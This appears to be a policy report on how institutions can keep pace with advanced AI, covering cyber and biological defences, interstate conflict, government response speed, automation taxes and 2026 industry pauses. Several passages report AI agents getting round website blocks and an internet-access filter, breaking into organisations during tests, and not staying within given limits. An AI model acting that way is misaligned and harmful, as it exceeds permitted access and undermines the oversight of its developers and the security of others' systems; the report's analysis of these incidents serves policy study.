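Haigh's advice after the December test was mostly familiar. He told organisations to disconnect systems that don't need the internet, keep tested backups and take offline any old machines that can't be repaired. He also wants them to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, not days. AI can write a repair that quickly, but a hospital may still have to wait for a supplier to approve it or for a quiet night to restart its systems. Public money is therefore better spent on installing repairs than on finding more flaws, at least for hospitals that already have a long list of repairs waiting.

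### Biological defences take longer

A company can send a software fix to a million computers overnight. Protecting a million people from a new disease takes longer, because somebody has to make masks, test a vaccine or improve the ventilation in thousands of buildings. AI can speed up designing these defenses much more than making and installing them.

Suppose a country needs 30 months to build a disease-monitoring network and stockpile protective equipment. If it starts when a dangerous capability first appears in a closed model, and an open-weight model has the same capability four months later, the country is exposed for 26 months. Doubling the lag to eight months would reduce the exposure to 22 months. In biology, starting early therefore matters much more than delaying open-weight access to the capability by a few months.

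Toner and Barak recommend similar defences, including disease monitoring, faster vaccine production and protective equipment. Most of these would also help against natural epidemics, so the money wouldn't be wasted if no attack came. Both want companies that make DNA to screen orders for signs of weapons work. Better screening might be quicker to introduce than the other measures because it depends more on software and rules than on new factories.

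Biological attackers face physical obstacles too. Barak points out that they need materials, equipment and a way to spread the agent without anyone noticing. This is one reason biological attacks are very rare and cyberattacks are common. He is less sure whether AI helps attackers or defenders more in biology, but thinks making models refuse dangerous questions is worthwhile because it gives society more time to build other defences.

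AI models already have much of the relevant knowledge of biology and chemistry. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that they outperform experts with doctorates on open-ended questions in both fields and on troubleshooting laboratory work. But people who get good answers from a model can still fail at the laboratory work itself.

In a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, Hong and co-authors tested whether AI helps novices complete laboratory tasks of the kind needed to work with viruses. Some of the 153 participants could use mid-2025 AI models and the internet, while the rest had only the internet. The trial's main measure was how many people completed the core set of tasks. With AI, 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% without it, which was not a significant difference. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, but those differences could also have been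 chance.

This is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers. But only about nine people completed the core tasks, so it doesn't show that AI gave no help. By a rough calculation, a trial of this size would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate. It also couldn't measure how much AI would help a trained biologist, who already has the practical skills but may lack one piece of specialist knowledge. Today's models are much more capable, so a similar trial with them could have a different result.

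### When the attacker is a government

Governments can attack with AI too, and may do so because they fear what a rival will do later. *AGI deployment as an act of aggression*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that other countries could reasonably see deploying artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level ability across most intellectual work, as a hostile act. An AGI that served its creator perfectly would give the creator's values enormous power over everyone else's. A government that expected to lose everything might bomb the data centres, even if it believed the system was aligned.

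In the post's thought experiment, the reader holds the button that would deploy such a system. Each of the world's eight billion people comes in, hears what the button does and receives a gun, with permission to use it if nothing else would stop the button being pressed. The author doubts that the person holding the button would survive the first hundred visitors. Since one visitor in a hundred might object violently to almost anything, this shows that a small minority could be dangerous if it had nuclear weapons, not that most people would oppose AGI.

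#### Why a sudden lead is dangerous

Whether a strike makes sense for the country falling behind depends on how much it expects to lose by waiting. Let *D* be that loss, *p* the chance that a strike prevents it, and *C* the cost of striking, including retaliation. On this simple account, striking looks better than waiting when

p × D > C

Suppose 100 represents all the power and security a country has now, and a strike with a 50% chance of working would make it lose 20. If the country would lose 60 by waiting (*D* = 60), the strike prevents an expected loss of 30 and looks worthwhile. If *D* is only 20, the strike prevents an expected loss of 10, which is less than the loss it causes. A rival's sudden lead is more dangerous than a slow one because it makes *D* larger and gives the country less time to catch up peacefully.

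Nuclear retaliation normally makes *C* too large for any strike to be worthwhile, but a leader close to having working missile defences could make *D* seem even larger. The leader could promise never to exploit its advantage, but the rival would have to trust that promise after losing the means to enforce it.

*AI and the Probability of Conflict* argues that a non-aggression pact would be hard to enforce because a country could hide advanced AI and copy it at almost no cost. Inspections could help if inspectors knew what to look for. The paper adds that governments might expect a war fought in cyberspace to stay there, which would make starting one seem less dangerous.

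Alignment doesn't remove this fear, because a government could be afraid of a system that faithfully serves its rival. It also can't easily check that the rival's system is aligned. In the comments on the post, the author points out that each country would have to trust its enemy not to have made a mistake.

A reader objected that the same argument would make industrialisation an act of aggression. If one company built AI that served only itself, another could sell AI that served its customers, and buyers would choose the second. The author replied that the post was mainly about a very fast arrival in which the winner takes everything. A slower arrival might be less dramatic, since even enemies don't usually launch deadly attacks just because one of them has become more productive.

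#### Why the leader might act first

The leading country might also try to get concessions from its rivals before they caught up. With a lead of only four months, it would have little time to build robot armies, but it might have time to break into its rivals' computer systems. It could therefore be more tempted to use a short lead for cyberattacks than for a conventional war. But it would have to be confident that its rivals couldn't retaliate by other means, and a few months' lead in software wouldn't by itself disarm a nuclear power.

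*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes a more extreme version. It predicts that AGI that follows human orders will spread to many groups, and argues that the first group to attack would probably win, by hiding its AI and improving it until the group was ready. According to the post, the first developer could prevent this only by stopping everyone else from building AGI, which would likely be difficult and perhaps bloody.

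A commenter on *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* pointed out a conflict between the claim that nobody could control the spread of AGI and the claim that one sudden attack could defeat everybody. If such an attack were possible, the first developer could use the same advantage to stop its competitors without much difficulty. If stopping them was too hard, a later attacker probably couldn't defeat everybody either. This makes it harder to believe both claims, but it doesn't rule out a war.

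#### Could sabotage keep the peace?

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a superintelligence strategy in 2025 that relies partly on a form of deterrence they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If one country aggressively pursued dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, strikes on data centres. Each country would know this and so wouldn't try. They think sabotage is easy enough that MAIM already describes the position of the leading powers.

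*Superintelligence Strategy* compares Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the threat to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance, to nuclear deterrence, but the timing is different. A nuclear power threatens to respond after an attack, which is usually hard to miss. Under MAIM, a state would have to act before a rival's AI project had harmed anyone, and it might not be able to tell a bid for dominance from ordinary commercial research. The project might succeed before the state had clear evidence, but acting on weak evidence could start the war it was trying to prevent.

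Sabotage might also achieve less than its planners hoped. Destroying a data centre doesn't destroy copies of the model elsewhere or the knowledge of how to train it. A country that expected sabotage could spread its computers across many sites or put them underground, which would make its intentions look worse. The proposal is more plausible if the most advanced projects still need enormous, visible data centres.

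Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists. Toner criticises this part of the strategy because small computers can eventually run what once needed a large data centre. But she thinks some of their tools, such as export controls on chips, are more realistic for limiting how many countries can build the most advanced systems. Export controls could therefore slow a government that needs hundreds of thousands of chips, even if they fail to stop a terrorist who needs only a few.

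#### Would a faster race be safer?

In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that much of the danger comes from the long period before AGI arrives, when governments can't tell how close their rivals are and may miscalculate. If she is right, a faster arrival could make the world more stable by shortening that period. In the same collection, Miles Brundage warns that racing leads developers to cut corners, which could cause accidents, misuse or violent conflict. Good alignment would reduce the risk of accidents, but a government in a hurry could still deploy a well-aligned system before its rivals understood what it was for.

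Kreps's argument works best if everyone can tell when the race is over. But a country might announce AGI to frighten its rivals or hide it to avoid provoking them, and either could prolong the uncertainty.

AI could also make some crises easier to manage. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) identify new vulnerabilities in nuclear forces and new ways for a nuclear war to begin, but also possible gains from more reliable warning systems and better arms control. A warning system that correctly recognised a false alarm could prevent a war. But if AI became much better at finding hidden missiles, the country that owned them might worry that they wouldn't survive a first strike.

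Rival governments also face some of the same attackers. Brookings and Tsinghua University have brought together American and Chinese experts to explore whether their countries could coordinate against AI misuse by non-state groups. An open-weight model published in either country could help a criminal attack a hospital in Chicago or Shanghai, so both governments could gain from warning each other about such attacks, even while competing in other areas.

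## Can governments respond in time?

Before a government can help people through a shock, officials have to notice it, legislators or ministers have to decide what to do, and agencies have to carry out the decision. The first attempt will usually contain mistakes that someone then has to correct, and each step adds to the total delay.

Suppose AI starts replacing a country's insurance clerks in January. The statistics agency needs six months to confirm the job losses, because the first few bad figures look like noise. Parliament takes another 18 months to pass a law supporting the clerks, and the benefits agency takes 12 more to write rules, hire staff and build software. Help arrives after three years. If technology is changing at ten times the usual pace, as in the "century in a decade" that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, those three years would bring thirty years of developments, so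 the help would be like a 2026 response to a problem noticed in the offices of 1996.

Correcting the law takes even longer. If it helps only people who were dismissed, and parliament needs 18 months to discover that new graduates get nothing and amend it, the whole process takes four and a half years. At ten times the usual pace, forty-five years of developments would happen in that time.

Preparation could remove most of this delay. A minister who already had the legal power to act might need 2 months instead of 18. If the agency had also built its software in advance and needed only 2 months, help would arrive after 10 months instead of 36.

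The thirty-year figure also overstates the problem for some laws. The need to pay rent wouldn't change ten times as fast, so a law that gives money to people without work could still be useful three years later. But a law that lists particular AI products and their developers' duties would probably be out of date before it took effect.

### The test of 2020

The COVID-19 pandemic is the best recent test of how governments handle a sudden shock. President Trump declared a national emergency on 13 March 2020 and signed the CARES Act, a relief package worth about $2.2 trillion, two weeks later. The Senate had passed it 96 to 0 the night before the government published the first disastrous figure on unemployment claims. Senators didn't need to wait for that figure because they could already see that restaurants had closed.

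The government paid people quickly when it already knew where to send the money. The tax agency had bank details for millions of people, and the first direct payments arrived in mid-April, less than three weeks after the Act became law. By early June the agency had sent about 160 million payments. But people whose bank details it didn't have had to wait for a cheque or a prepaid card. In September the agency was still writing to about 9 million people who might be owed a payment and hadn't claimed it, typically because they earned too little to need to file a tax return.

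State unemployment offices did much worse. Within a few weeks, new claims rose from under 300,000 a week to about 6 million a week. Florida's website failed so badly that the state handed out paper forms, and New Jersey's governor appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL, a programming language from 1959. States had made well over 90% of first payments on time before the crisis, but only about half by June.

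Many states' old computers couldn't easily calculate a percentage of each person's lost wages, so Congress added a flat $600 a week to everyone's benefit. The economists Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra estimated that over two thirds of eligible workers could receive more than they had earned at work. Weak identity checks also made fraud easier. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, later estimated that fraud took between $100 billion and $135 billion, or 11% to 15% of all unemployment benefits paid during the pandemic.

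Covid-19 vaccines came faster than most experts had expected. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, Moderna gave its first volunteer a dose in March, and American regulators authorised the Pfizer vaccine on 11 December. By then nearly 300,000 Americans had died of the disease, and vaccination did not open to all adults until April 2021.

This speed depended on earlier work. Researchers had spent decades on the mRNA method behind both vaccines, and had already learned from experiments on a related coronavirus how to stabilise the protein that the vaccines copy. The federal government also paid companies to manufacture doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. If a vaccine had failed its trial, the government would have thrown its doses away.

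### A shock that doesn't end

A government preparing for AI could copy much of this. It could collect payment details from people who don't file tax returns, and build software for several kinds of support, some of which it might never use. Cheap AI should be very good at replacing the states' old software. Simple rules also matter, because the tax agency could send nearly everybody a fixed sum long before a state office could assess each claim.

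The political conditions of the pandemic would be harder to reproduce. It hit nearly every district in the same month, whereas Barak worries in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* that the risk from AI may be "diffuse, politically contested, and gradual until it is not".

Most of the relief in 2020 was also designed to be temporary. The government borrowed money to support people until their workplaces reopened, and it gave small firms loans that it would forgive if they kept their staff. Temporary support would not be enough if AI permanently took over the work. The CARES Act cost about 10% of a year's GDP. In the extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues modelled, restoring the income of office workers would take about 9% of GDP *every year*. A government would have to pay for most of that with taxes, which would leave some voters worse off, so a vote like the Senate's 96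 to 0 for the CARES Act would be very unlikely.

Temporary laws can also expire before a replacement is ready. Congress had known since March 2020 that the extra $600 would end in July, but legislators couldn't agree on a replacement until late December. Child poverty, on the official measure that counts benefits and tax credits, fell to 5.2% in 2021 and rose to 12.4% in 2022 after the extra payments stopped. The United States was able to reduce hardship in an emergency, but it didn't turn that help into a lasting system.

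### Six years for the EU's AI Act

Legislators have been much slower with AI. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, during the negotiations, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the original proposal had barely considered. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties take effect over several years.

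The duties for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, were due to start on 2 August 2026. But the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply weren't ready. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties, and the postponement took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. Most of the duties will now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, on 2 August 2028.

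If there are no more delays, the EU will have taken a little over three years to decide on the law and more than three further years to carry it out. A faster law might not have been better, since one passed in 2021 would have barely covered the general-purpose models behind ChatGPT and its rivals. The amendment took only eight months, so the EU can correct its laws fairly quickly. It mostly gave companies more time, which was easy for them to support. It also banned, from December 2026, AI systems that produce sexual images of children or of people who haven't consented, an obvious harm that was hard to defend.

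### An accord and a task force

The United States has moved faster by making the commitments voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on what he calls "super intelligence". It provides for internal controls and outside auditors, and Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton* describes it as a way for the companies to police themselves.

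On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Clayton is a lawyer who used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* quotes him saying "the risk of not being first is high", which suggests he has to balance preparing for AI against speeding it up.

The force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter, which set a 120-day deadline, 12 February 2027, for working out how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force also commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers and planned a system for companies to report breaches and other incidents. The force didn't discuss any new laws or rules. The study will cover cyber security, biosecurity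 and control of models, but not employment.

The Justice Department set up its own task force in October, partly to deal with Clayton's group. The task force's jobs include coordinating prosecutions and advising on laws that promote AI "without burdensome regulation", according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

Clayton's group then met the six companies on 3 December and set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year, and to set minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. Each will also "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review by that date whether it is keeping to the accord. Hiring an auditor within about three months of signing is quick by government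 standards, but a company that missed the deadline would not be breaking the law.

Three bills now before Congress would each bind AI companies and create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of these, but think its biggest problem is time. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. If the bill became law in June 2027, they would take effect in December 2028. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by about four months on average, so by then they could have matched four more rounds of closed models.

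The bill's two speeds are a sensible response to this. Stopping something takes an order and somebody to obey it, but a testing regime needs inspectors, standards and laboratories, and the government has little of that capacity at present. Broadband Breakfast's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the small federal centre that tests AI models has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The US centre has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research.

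### Twelve weeks to report a break-in

On 18 June 2026, during an internal test, an OpenAI agent was looking for information on public spending on medicines. An Australian government website with statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance, blocked some of its requests. The agent got around the blocks and saw aggregate statistics and internal file names that weren't public. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

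According to official documents cited in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government took almost three months to find out about the breach. OpenAI had logged the incident by 12 August, up to 55 days after it happened, and emailed the government 29 days later, on 10 September. An official saw the email the next day, but the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

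OpenAI attributed the gap between August and September to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Checking the facts was reasonable, but OpenAI could still have done so after sending a short warning on 13 August. The company also emailed a public mailbox for reporting security flaws instead of contacting the government directly, which the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called unacceptable.

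A well-aligned agent would have stopped when the website refused it, so the break-in would not have happened in the scenario this question assumes. The reporting delay still could, because people caused it. A company could take just as long to tell a government that its perfectly obedient model had learned to break into hospital networks. The same 84 days between the event and the email would use up about two thirds of a four-month head start.

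Once Albanese's government learned of the incident, it quickly set up a taskforce, started a forensic investigation and asked for the website's data to be moved to a better-protected website. The taskforce is considering whether existing law suits AI agents, and the government plans an AI safety law for 2027. A legal duty to report such incidents within, say, three days would have saved more time than anything the government could have done after 10 September.

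### Fast officials and slow courts

The executive, meaning the president or ministers and the agencies under them, can adopt a new tool by signing a contract. Barak thinks legislatures and courts have been much slower to adapt to AI, and he fears they won't be able to check an executive that moves "at AI speed".

Suppose a benefits agency decides 50,000 claims a month, claimants appeal 2% of the decisions, and a tribunal can hear at most 1,000 appeals a month. With AI, the agency then decides 200,000 claims a month. Appeals rise to 4,000 a month, so the queue grows by 3,000 a month. After a year it holds 36,000 appeals, three years' work for the tribunal. Even if decisions are as accurate as before, someone wrongly refused help now has to wait three years for it.

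The tribunal could use AI too. If this let it hear 2,000 appeals a month, the queue after a year would be 24,000 appeals, or one year's work. That is much better, but the queue would still be growing, and the judges have good reasons not to let software decide the cases.

Delay also gives the executive power over what the law means in practice. A court may find that a surveillance programme was illegal after the agency has used the results and moved on to another. Barak points out that many limits on government weren't designed for AI that can identify people in anonymous data or watch a whole population. AI would also replace some of the officials who might have refused an illegal order, as in the coups that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe.

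His remedy is to give strong AI to the people who do the checking, including legislators, the press and ordinary citizens. Legislators also need independent experts, but recent changes are making the federal testing centre less independent. Broadband Breakfast cites two former officials who say the White House recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is meant to be an independent part of the Commerce Department. Supporters think this could bring the centre more influence and money. But staff who report to the White House are less able to tell Congress that the White House is wrong.

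### What the Federal Reserve can do

Central banks can act without waiting for a legislature, so people may look to them first if unemployment rises. Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Federal Reserve, told a conference on AI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026 that "our job is to prepare for whatever comes next". The Straits Times' *US Fed’s Warsh says emerging technologies to have ‘significant impact’* reports that he described scenarios ranging from strong growth near full employment to higher unemployment. In one, the returns on AI disappoint investors and share prices fall. People Matters quotes him as saying the economy would then recover in time, "but without the productivity gains".

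Lower interest rates would work reasonably well against a slump in spending. They make borrowing cheaper, so households and firms spend more and employers rehire. They work less well when AI has displaced workers. Suppose a million people lose their jobs, 400,000 because customers are spending less and 600,000 because AI has taken over their work. Extra spending could bring back most of the 400,000 jobs. But if the other 600,000 people worked in insurance, and customers bought more insurance, the companies would run more software instead of rehiring them.

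The extra spending could still create jobs for electricians and care assistants, making it easier for displaced clerks to find work. Past a certain point, though, employers would compete for the same few trained people, and wages and prices would rise without many more clerks finding work. The Federal Reserve can keep displacement from turning into a general recession, but it is up to Congress to get workers trained and to decide how much of the profit from AI goes to the people it replaced.

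Interest rates could even rise while AI is displacing workers. *Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that many of Warsh's colleagues blame data centre construction for faster inflation, and that recent figures led many of them to signal support for higher rates. Warsh expects AI to make the economy efficient enough to grow without adding to inflation. Both could be right, because the data centres have to be built before the efficiency gains arrive. A clerk who loses her job in between might also face a more expensive mortgage.

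The bank also has to notice the change before it can respond. In *Productivity growth and the challenge of real-time policymaking*, Williams (2026), who runs the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, calls understanding structural change as it happens one of the most fundamental challenges for economic policymakers. This is hard partly because nobody can observe the natural rate of unemployment, roughly the lowest rate an economy can sustain without rising inflation. If AI had raised it from 4% to 6%, officials who still believed it was 4% would keep stimulating the economy when workers needed retraining instead.

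Warsh has set up a task force on productivity and jobs to study such questions. *Letter to Chair Warsh on the Task Force on Productivity and Jobs* (2026), from Senator Warnock's office, objects that all three task force leaders have financial ties to the AI industry: the investor Marc Andreessen, the economist Charles Jones and the Microsoft executive Asha Sharma. People with such ties often have the best information, so it would be foolish to leave them out. But they also have an interest in how the bank describes job losses, which is a reason to include some people without that interest.

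### What visible harm can set in motion

Optimists about government can fairly reply that legislatures look slow because most of the time nothing forces them to hurry. Congress passed the 2008 bank rescue less than three weeks after Lehman Brothers collapsed, and it passed the CARES Act even faster. On this view, legislatures have been slow to act on AI mostly because it hasn't yet hurt enough voters.

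The politics of late 2026 gives this view some support. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice in the midterm elections, which gave the Democrats both houses of Congress. House members from both parties have formed a group to investigate AI incidents as they happen and advise Congress on how to respond. Lau and colleagues also think the states may move faster than Congress, although TVW notes that Trump has signed executive orders to limit state regulation of AI. None of this has become law yet, and Trump, who prefers voluntary agreements, can veto any bill Congress passes.

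Legislating quickly is also risky. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance, within seven weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks. The government later relied on it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, and Congress didn't stop this until 2015. Panicked legislators may leave out the expiry dates and independent checks that would make their mistakes easier to correct.

A fast reaction to visible harm is good enough only if the harm can still be undone by then. Lost income can mostly be restored, because a government can backdate payments. But a clerk who receives a year's support a year late won't get back the house she had to sell in the meantime. A missed start to a career is harder to repair, and studies of people who graduated in recessions find that many earned less for around ten years.

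For other harms, any response after the event is too late. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after thousands of people have copied it, or revive patients who died while a hospital's computers were down. A government therefore needs the power to delay a dangerous release, and staff who can judge whether a release is dangerous, before anyone has been harmed, which is when both are politically hardest to get.

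Damage to elections, courts or the press is different because it weakens the means of correcting every other harm. Voters punished the governing party in November 2026 because they could see what they disliked and still had a vote that counted. If an executive used AI to escape oversight before voters could act, everyone might see the harm without it leading to any response.

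## Slowing AI or strengthening society

If institutions are likely to react too slowly to AI, a country can slow the technology down or make itself less vulnerable before it arrives. Economists were studying this choice before AI agents were a concern, when they asked whether robots and Chinese imports could come too fast even if they made a country richer in the end.

### Why firms might automate too fast

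Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, argue that slowing automation can be justified even if the government doesn't care about equality. Displaced workers take a long time to change occupations and can't borrow much against their future pay while they retrain. A former claims handler may be confident of earning a decent wage as an electrician in three years, but a bank won't lend her three years' rent against that wage.

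Suppose an insurer buys AI licences until the last one only just breaks even. With interest at 2%, that licence lowers economic output by 100 this year, while the workers it displaces retrain, and raises it by 102 next year, once they have new jobs. The insurer is indifferent between buying it and not. Suppose also that the displaced workers' pay falls by the full 100 and then rises by the full 102. A worker who could borrow 100 at 2% would be indifferent too, but someone living on half her old wage, with no credit, would much rather have the 100 now. Skipping the licence would help her and cost the insurer almost nothing, but the insurer may buy it anyway because it has no reason to consider when her income falls.

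If the government could give or lend her enough money to get through the year, this reason for slowing automation would disappear. Beraja and Zorzi assume that governments can't fully do this and ask what a temporary tax on automation could achieve instead.

In a more detailed version of the model, fitted to American data that include the path of wages since 1980, half of the eventual automation happens within 16 years without a tax and within 22 years with the best tax found. That tax starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and is roughly zero by year 25. It benefits workers in the automated occupations as much as a 0.80% rise in their consumption would. By the same measure, other workers lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%, and the overall gain is 0.20%.

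The estimated gain is small, and an earlier version of the paper, Beraja and Zorzi (2022), put it at 4%, twenty times as large. The direction of the result is therefore more reliable than its size. Wage supplements that did the same for displaced workers would cost about $20,000 per worker, or $200 billion if AI displaced ten million people.

### A tax that shrinks as people move

Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, recommend a similar tax for a different reason. An extra dollar does more good for somebody whose pay has just fallen than for somebody whose pay is rising, and slowing the use of a technology props up wages in the jobs it threatens. If we keep only the displaced workers' side of their formula, it becomes

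tax rate = (W ÷ M) × G × E

Here W is the total pay of the people still in the threatened occupation, and M is what firms spend on the technology that replaces them. G is how much more an extra dollar is worth to those people than to the average person, and E is the percentage by which their wage falls when use of the technology rises by 1%.

Suppose the threatened workers' total pay (W) is 200, spending on the technology (M) is 100, an extra dollar is worth 15% more to those workers, and E is 0.2. The tax should be 2 × 0.15 × 0.2, or 6%. Ten years later, W has halved because many of the workers have moved to other jobs, and M has doubled. The same formula now gives a tax of 1.5%. Most of the people the tax was meant to help have left, so holding up wages in their old occupation does little good.

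Lehr and Restrepo then apply the full formula to two past shocks in the United States:

| | Automation of routine jobs | Chinese imports |
|---|---|---|
| **Affected workers who move to other work each year** | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| **Their loss of welfare without a tax** | 1–3% | 9.5–12% |
| **Best tax in the early years** | 7.5–10% (1985–1995) | 5–10% (1991–2000) |
| **When the tax could fall to 1%, at the earliest** | 2020 | 2005 |
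| **Result for affected workers** | No loss, or a gain of up to 1% | Loss of less than 9% |

At these rates, it takes about 26 years for half of the people in routine jobs to leave those jobs, and nearly 39 years for half of the workers competing with Chinese imports to leave theirs. Even the best tax leaves the second group with most of its loss.

They also examine Colombia, which cut its effective tariffs by 37.5% in two years after 1990. They think tariffs should still have been at a quarter of their original level in 2000. The quick cut would have been right only if about 20% of workers in the protected industries could move each year, but the real figure was about 3%.

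#### Taxing the use of AI or slowing its progress

Lehr and Restrepo found no gain in either American case from slower technological *progress*, even without a tax.

Suppose firms spend 1,000 a year on automation, and a 5% tax makes them drop 50 of it. They drop the uses that saved them between nothing and 5%, so the economy loses only about 1.25. The government also collects about 48 in tax, which it can pay out. If slower progress made the technology 5% more expensive instead, the economy would lose about 50, because every use would be affected and there would be no tax revenue to pay out.

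The economic case for a tax on replacing workers is therefore much stronger than the one for a pause in training new models. A pause needs some other justification, such as security or the overload of governments. Firms can avoid the tax, however, by running an open-weight model on their own computers without telling the tax office, or by moving the work to a country with no such tax.

### If there is no better job to move to

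Both papers assume that displaced workers have better jobs to move to. In Beraja and Zorzi's model, these workers want to borrow because their pay will recover. If AI can also do the job that the claims handler is training for, her pay won't recover, and the bank is right to refuse the loan. Helping her is then simply redistribution, and a government that didn't care about equality would have no reason to do it.

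Lehr and Restrepo's tax fades because people leave the threatened occupation. If they have no other work to move to, that reason for ending it no longer applies, but the tax also does little for them. In their model, the machine's cost sets the wage of anyone still competing with it. If a machine does the work for $5 an hour, a 10% tax lets a person earn $5.50. Cheap AI would push the wage towards zero, and only an enormous tax could hold it up. Permanent income support, funded by AI profits, would help far more.

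Szkróbka (2026) looks at a less extreme case, in which office workers can still move to manual jobs. He finds that the government should start taxing AI when those workers begin to consider switching, which may happen once AI is good enough at replacing people across cognitive tasks. The tax would therefore start quite late, when a care assistant's wage would look attractive to an accountant.

The two American cases also unfolded over decades. If adoption took three years instead of 16, the tax would have to slow it far more to give people time to retrain, so we can infer little from the effect of adding six years to the slower process.

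### Avoid, defend, remedy

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Jamie Bernardi and colleagues look for measures that work however fast AI advances. They divide the route to harm into five steps: somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, this causes an initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Slowing AI acts on the first two steps. Adaptation takes those as given and acts on the other three, by *avoiding* the dangerous use, *defending* against the initial harm or *remedying* its wider effects.

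One of their cases is election manipulation. Suppose that two days before a vote, a recording appears in which a candidate for mayor seems to admit taking bribes. Somebody made it with an altered open-weight model, so the alignment of everyone else's AI didn't prevent it.

The city could have *avoided* some of this if election interference were a crime and social media sites asked for evidence that each account belonged to a person. It could *defend* itself with tools that detect the fake recording and label it, and with genuine recordings that carry a secure record of their origin. If voters still believed the fake, the *remedy* would be an open, impartial investigation and, in an extreme case, a new election. Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have rerun elections.

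Defences can also backfire. If voters learn that any recording may be fake, a mayor who took bribes can dismiss a genuine recording as fake, which researchers call the "liar's dividend". Bernardi and colleagues offer a way to notice which measures are missing, but they don't rank the measures or claim that they would work.

#### Brakes, steers, buffers and shifts

Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) offers a similar scheme for jobs. *Brakes* slow the replacement of workers without discouraging firms from using AI. For example, in 2025 Illinois banned AI from replacing community college teachers and mental health professionals. *Steers* influence what employers and workers choose. Bills in New York would tax companies that replace people, or deny those companies subsidies. A recruitment drive could encourage students to go into nursing.

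*Buffers* reduce the hardship through measures such as unemployment insurance or the "right to retraining" that New Jersey legislators have proposed. *Shifts* change the place of paid work in people's lives through measures such as a shorter working week or a public fund that shares out the wealth AI creates. The scheme includes pacing as well as adaptation, and its author thinks governments need all four kinds of measure.

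It is hard to slow the replacement of workers without slowing the use of AI. If each clerk at an insurer handles twice as many claims with an AI assistant, the insurer can halve its staff by leaving vacancies unfilled, without ever directly replacing a person with a machine. Illinois law avoids this difficulty by naming particular professions. A 2024 California law requires human judgement in sensitive decisions, such as those on health insurance benefits, but one person could give that judgement on a great many cases a day.

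### Who slowed down in 2026, and why

AI companies did slow some of their work in 2026, but they did so after security incidents, not to protect jobs. OpenAI announced in August that, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. At the end of August it said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

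On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got round a filter on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools until it had better safeguards. The Associated Press linked the pause to incidents in the summer, when agents probed US government websites. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which didn't reliably stay within the limits it was given in tests.

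These were all failures of alignment or security. If developers fixed them, they would lose their main reasons for pausing just as their systems became good enough to replace whole departments. So in this report's scenario, companies would probably slow down less often than they did in 2026, unless governments gave them another reason to.

#### Proposals for a slower pace

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, the industry would coordinate its pace, and governments would then cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators on its own, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. But evaluators can only report how fast a company is moving, and the steps that would slow it down depend on rivals. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown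 wasn't necessary, and Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

Little has changed since October. Companies' commitments under the White House accord cover controls and audits, not the speed of development. By December, AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version than the one OpenAI shelved, so the September pause apparently didn't slow development for long.

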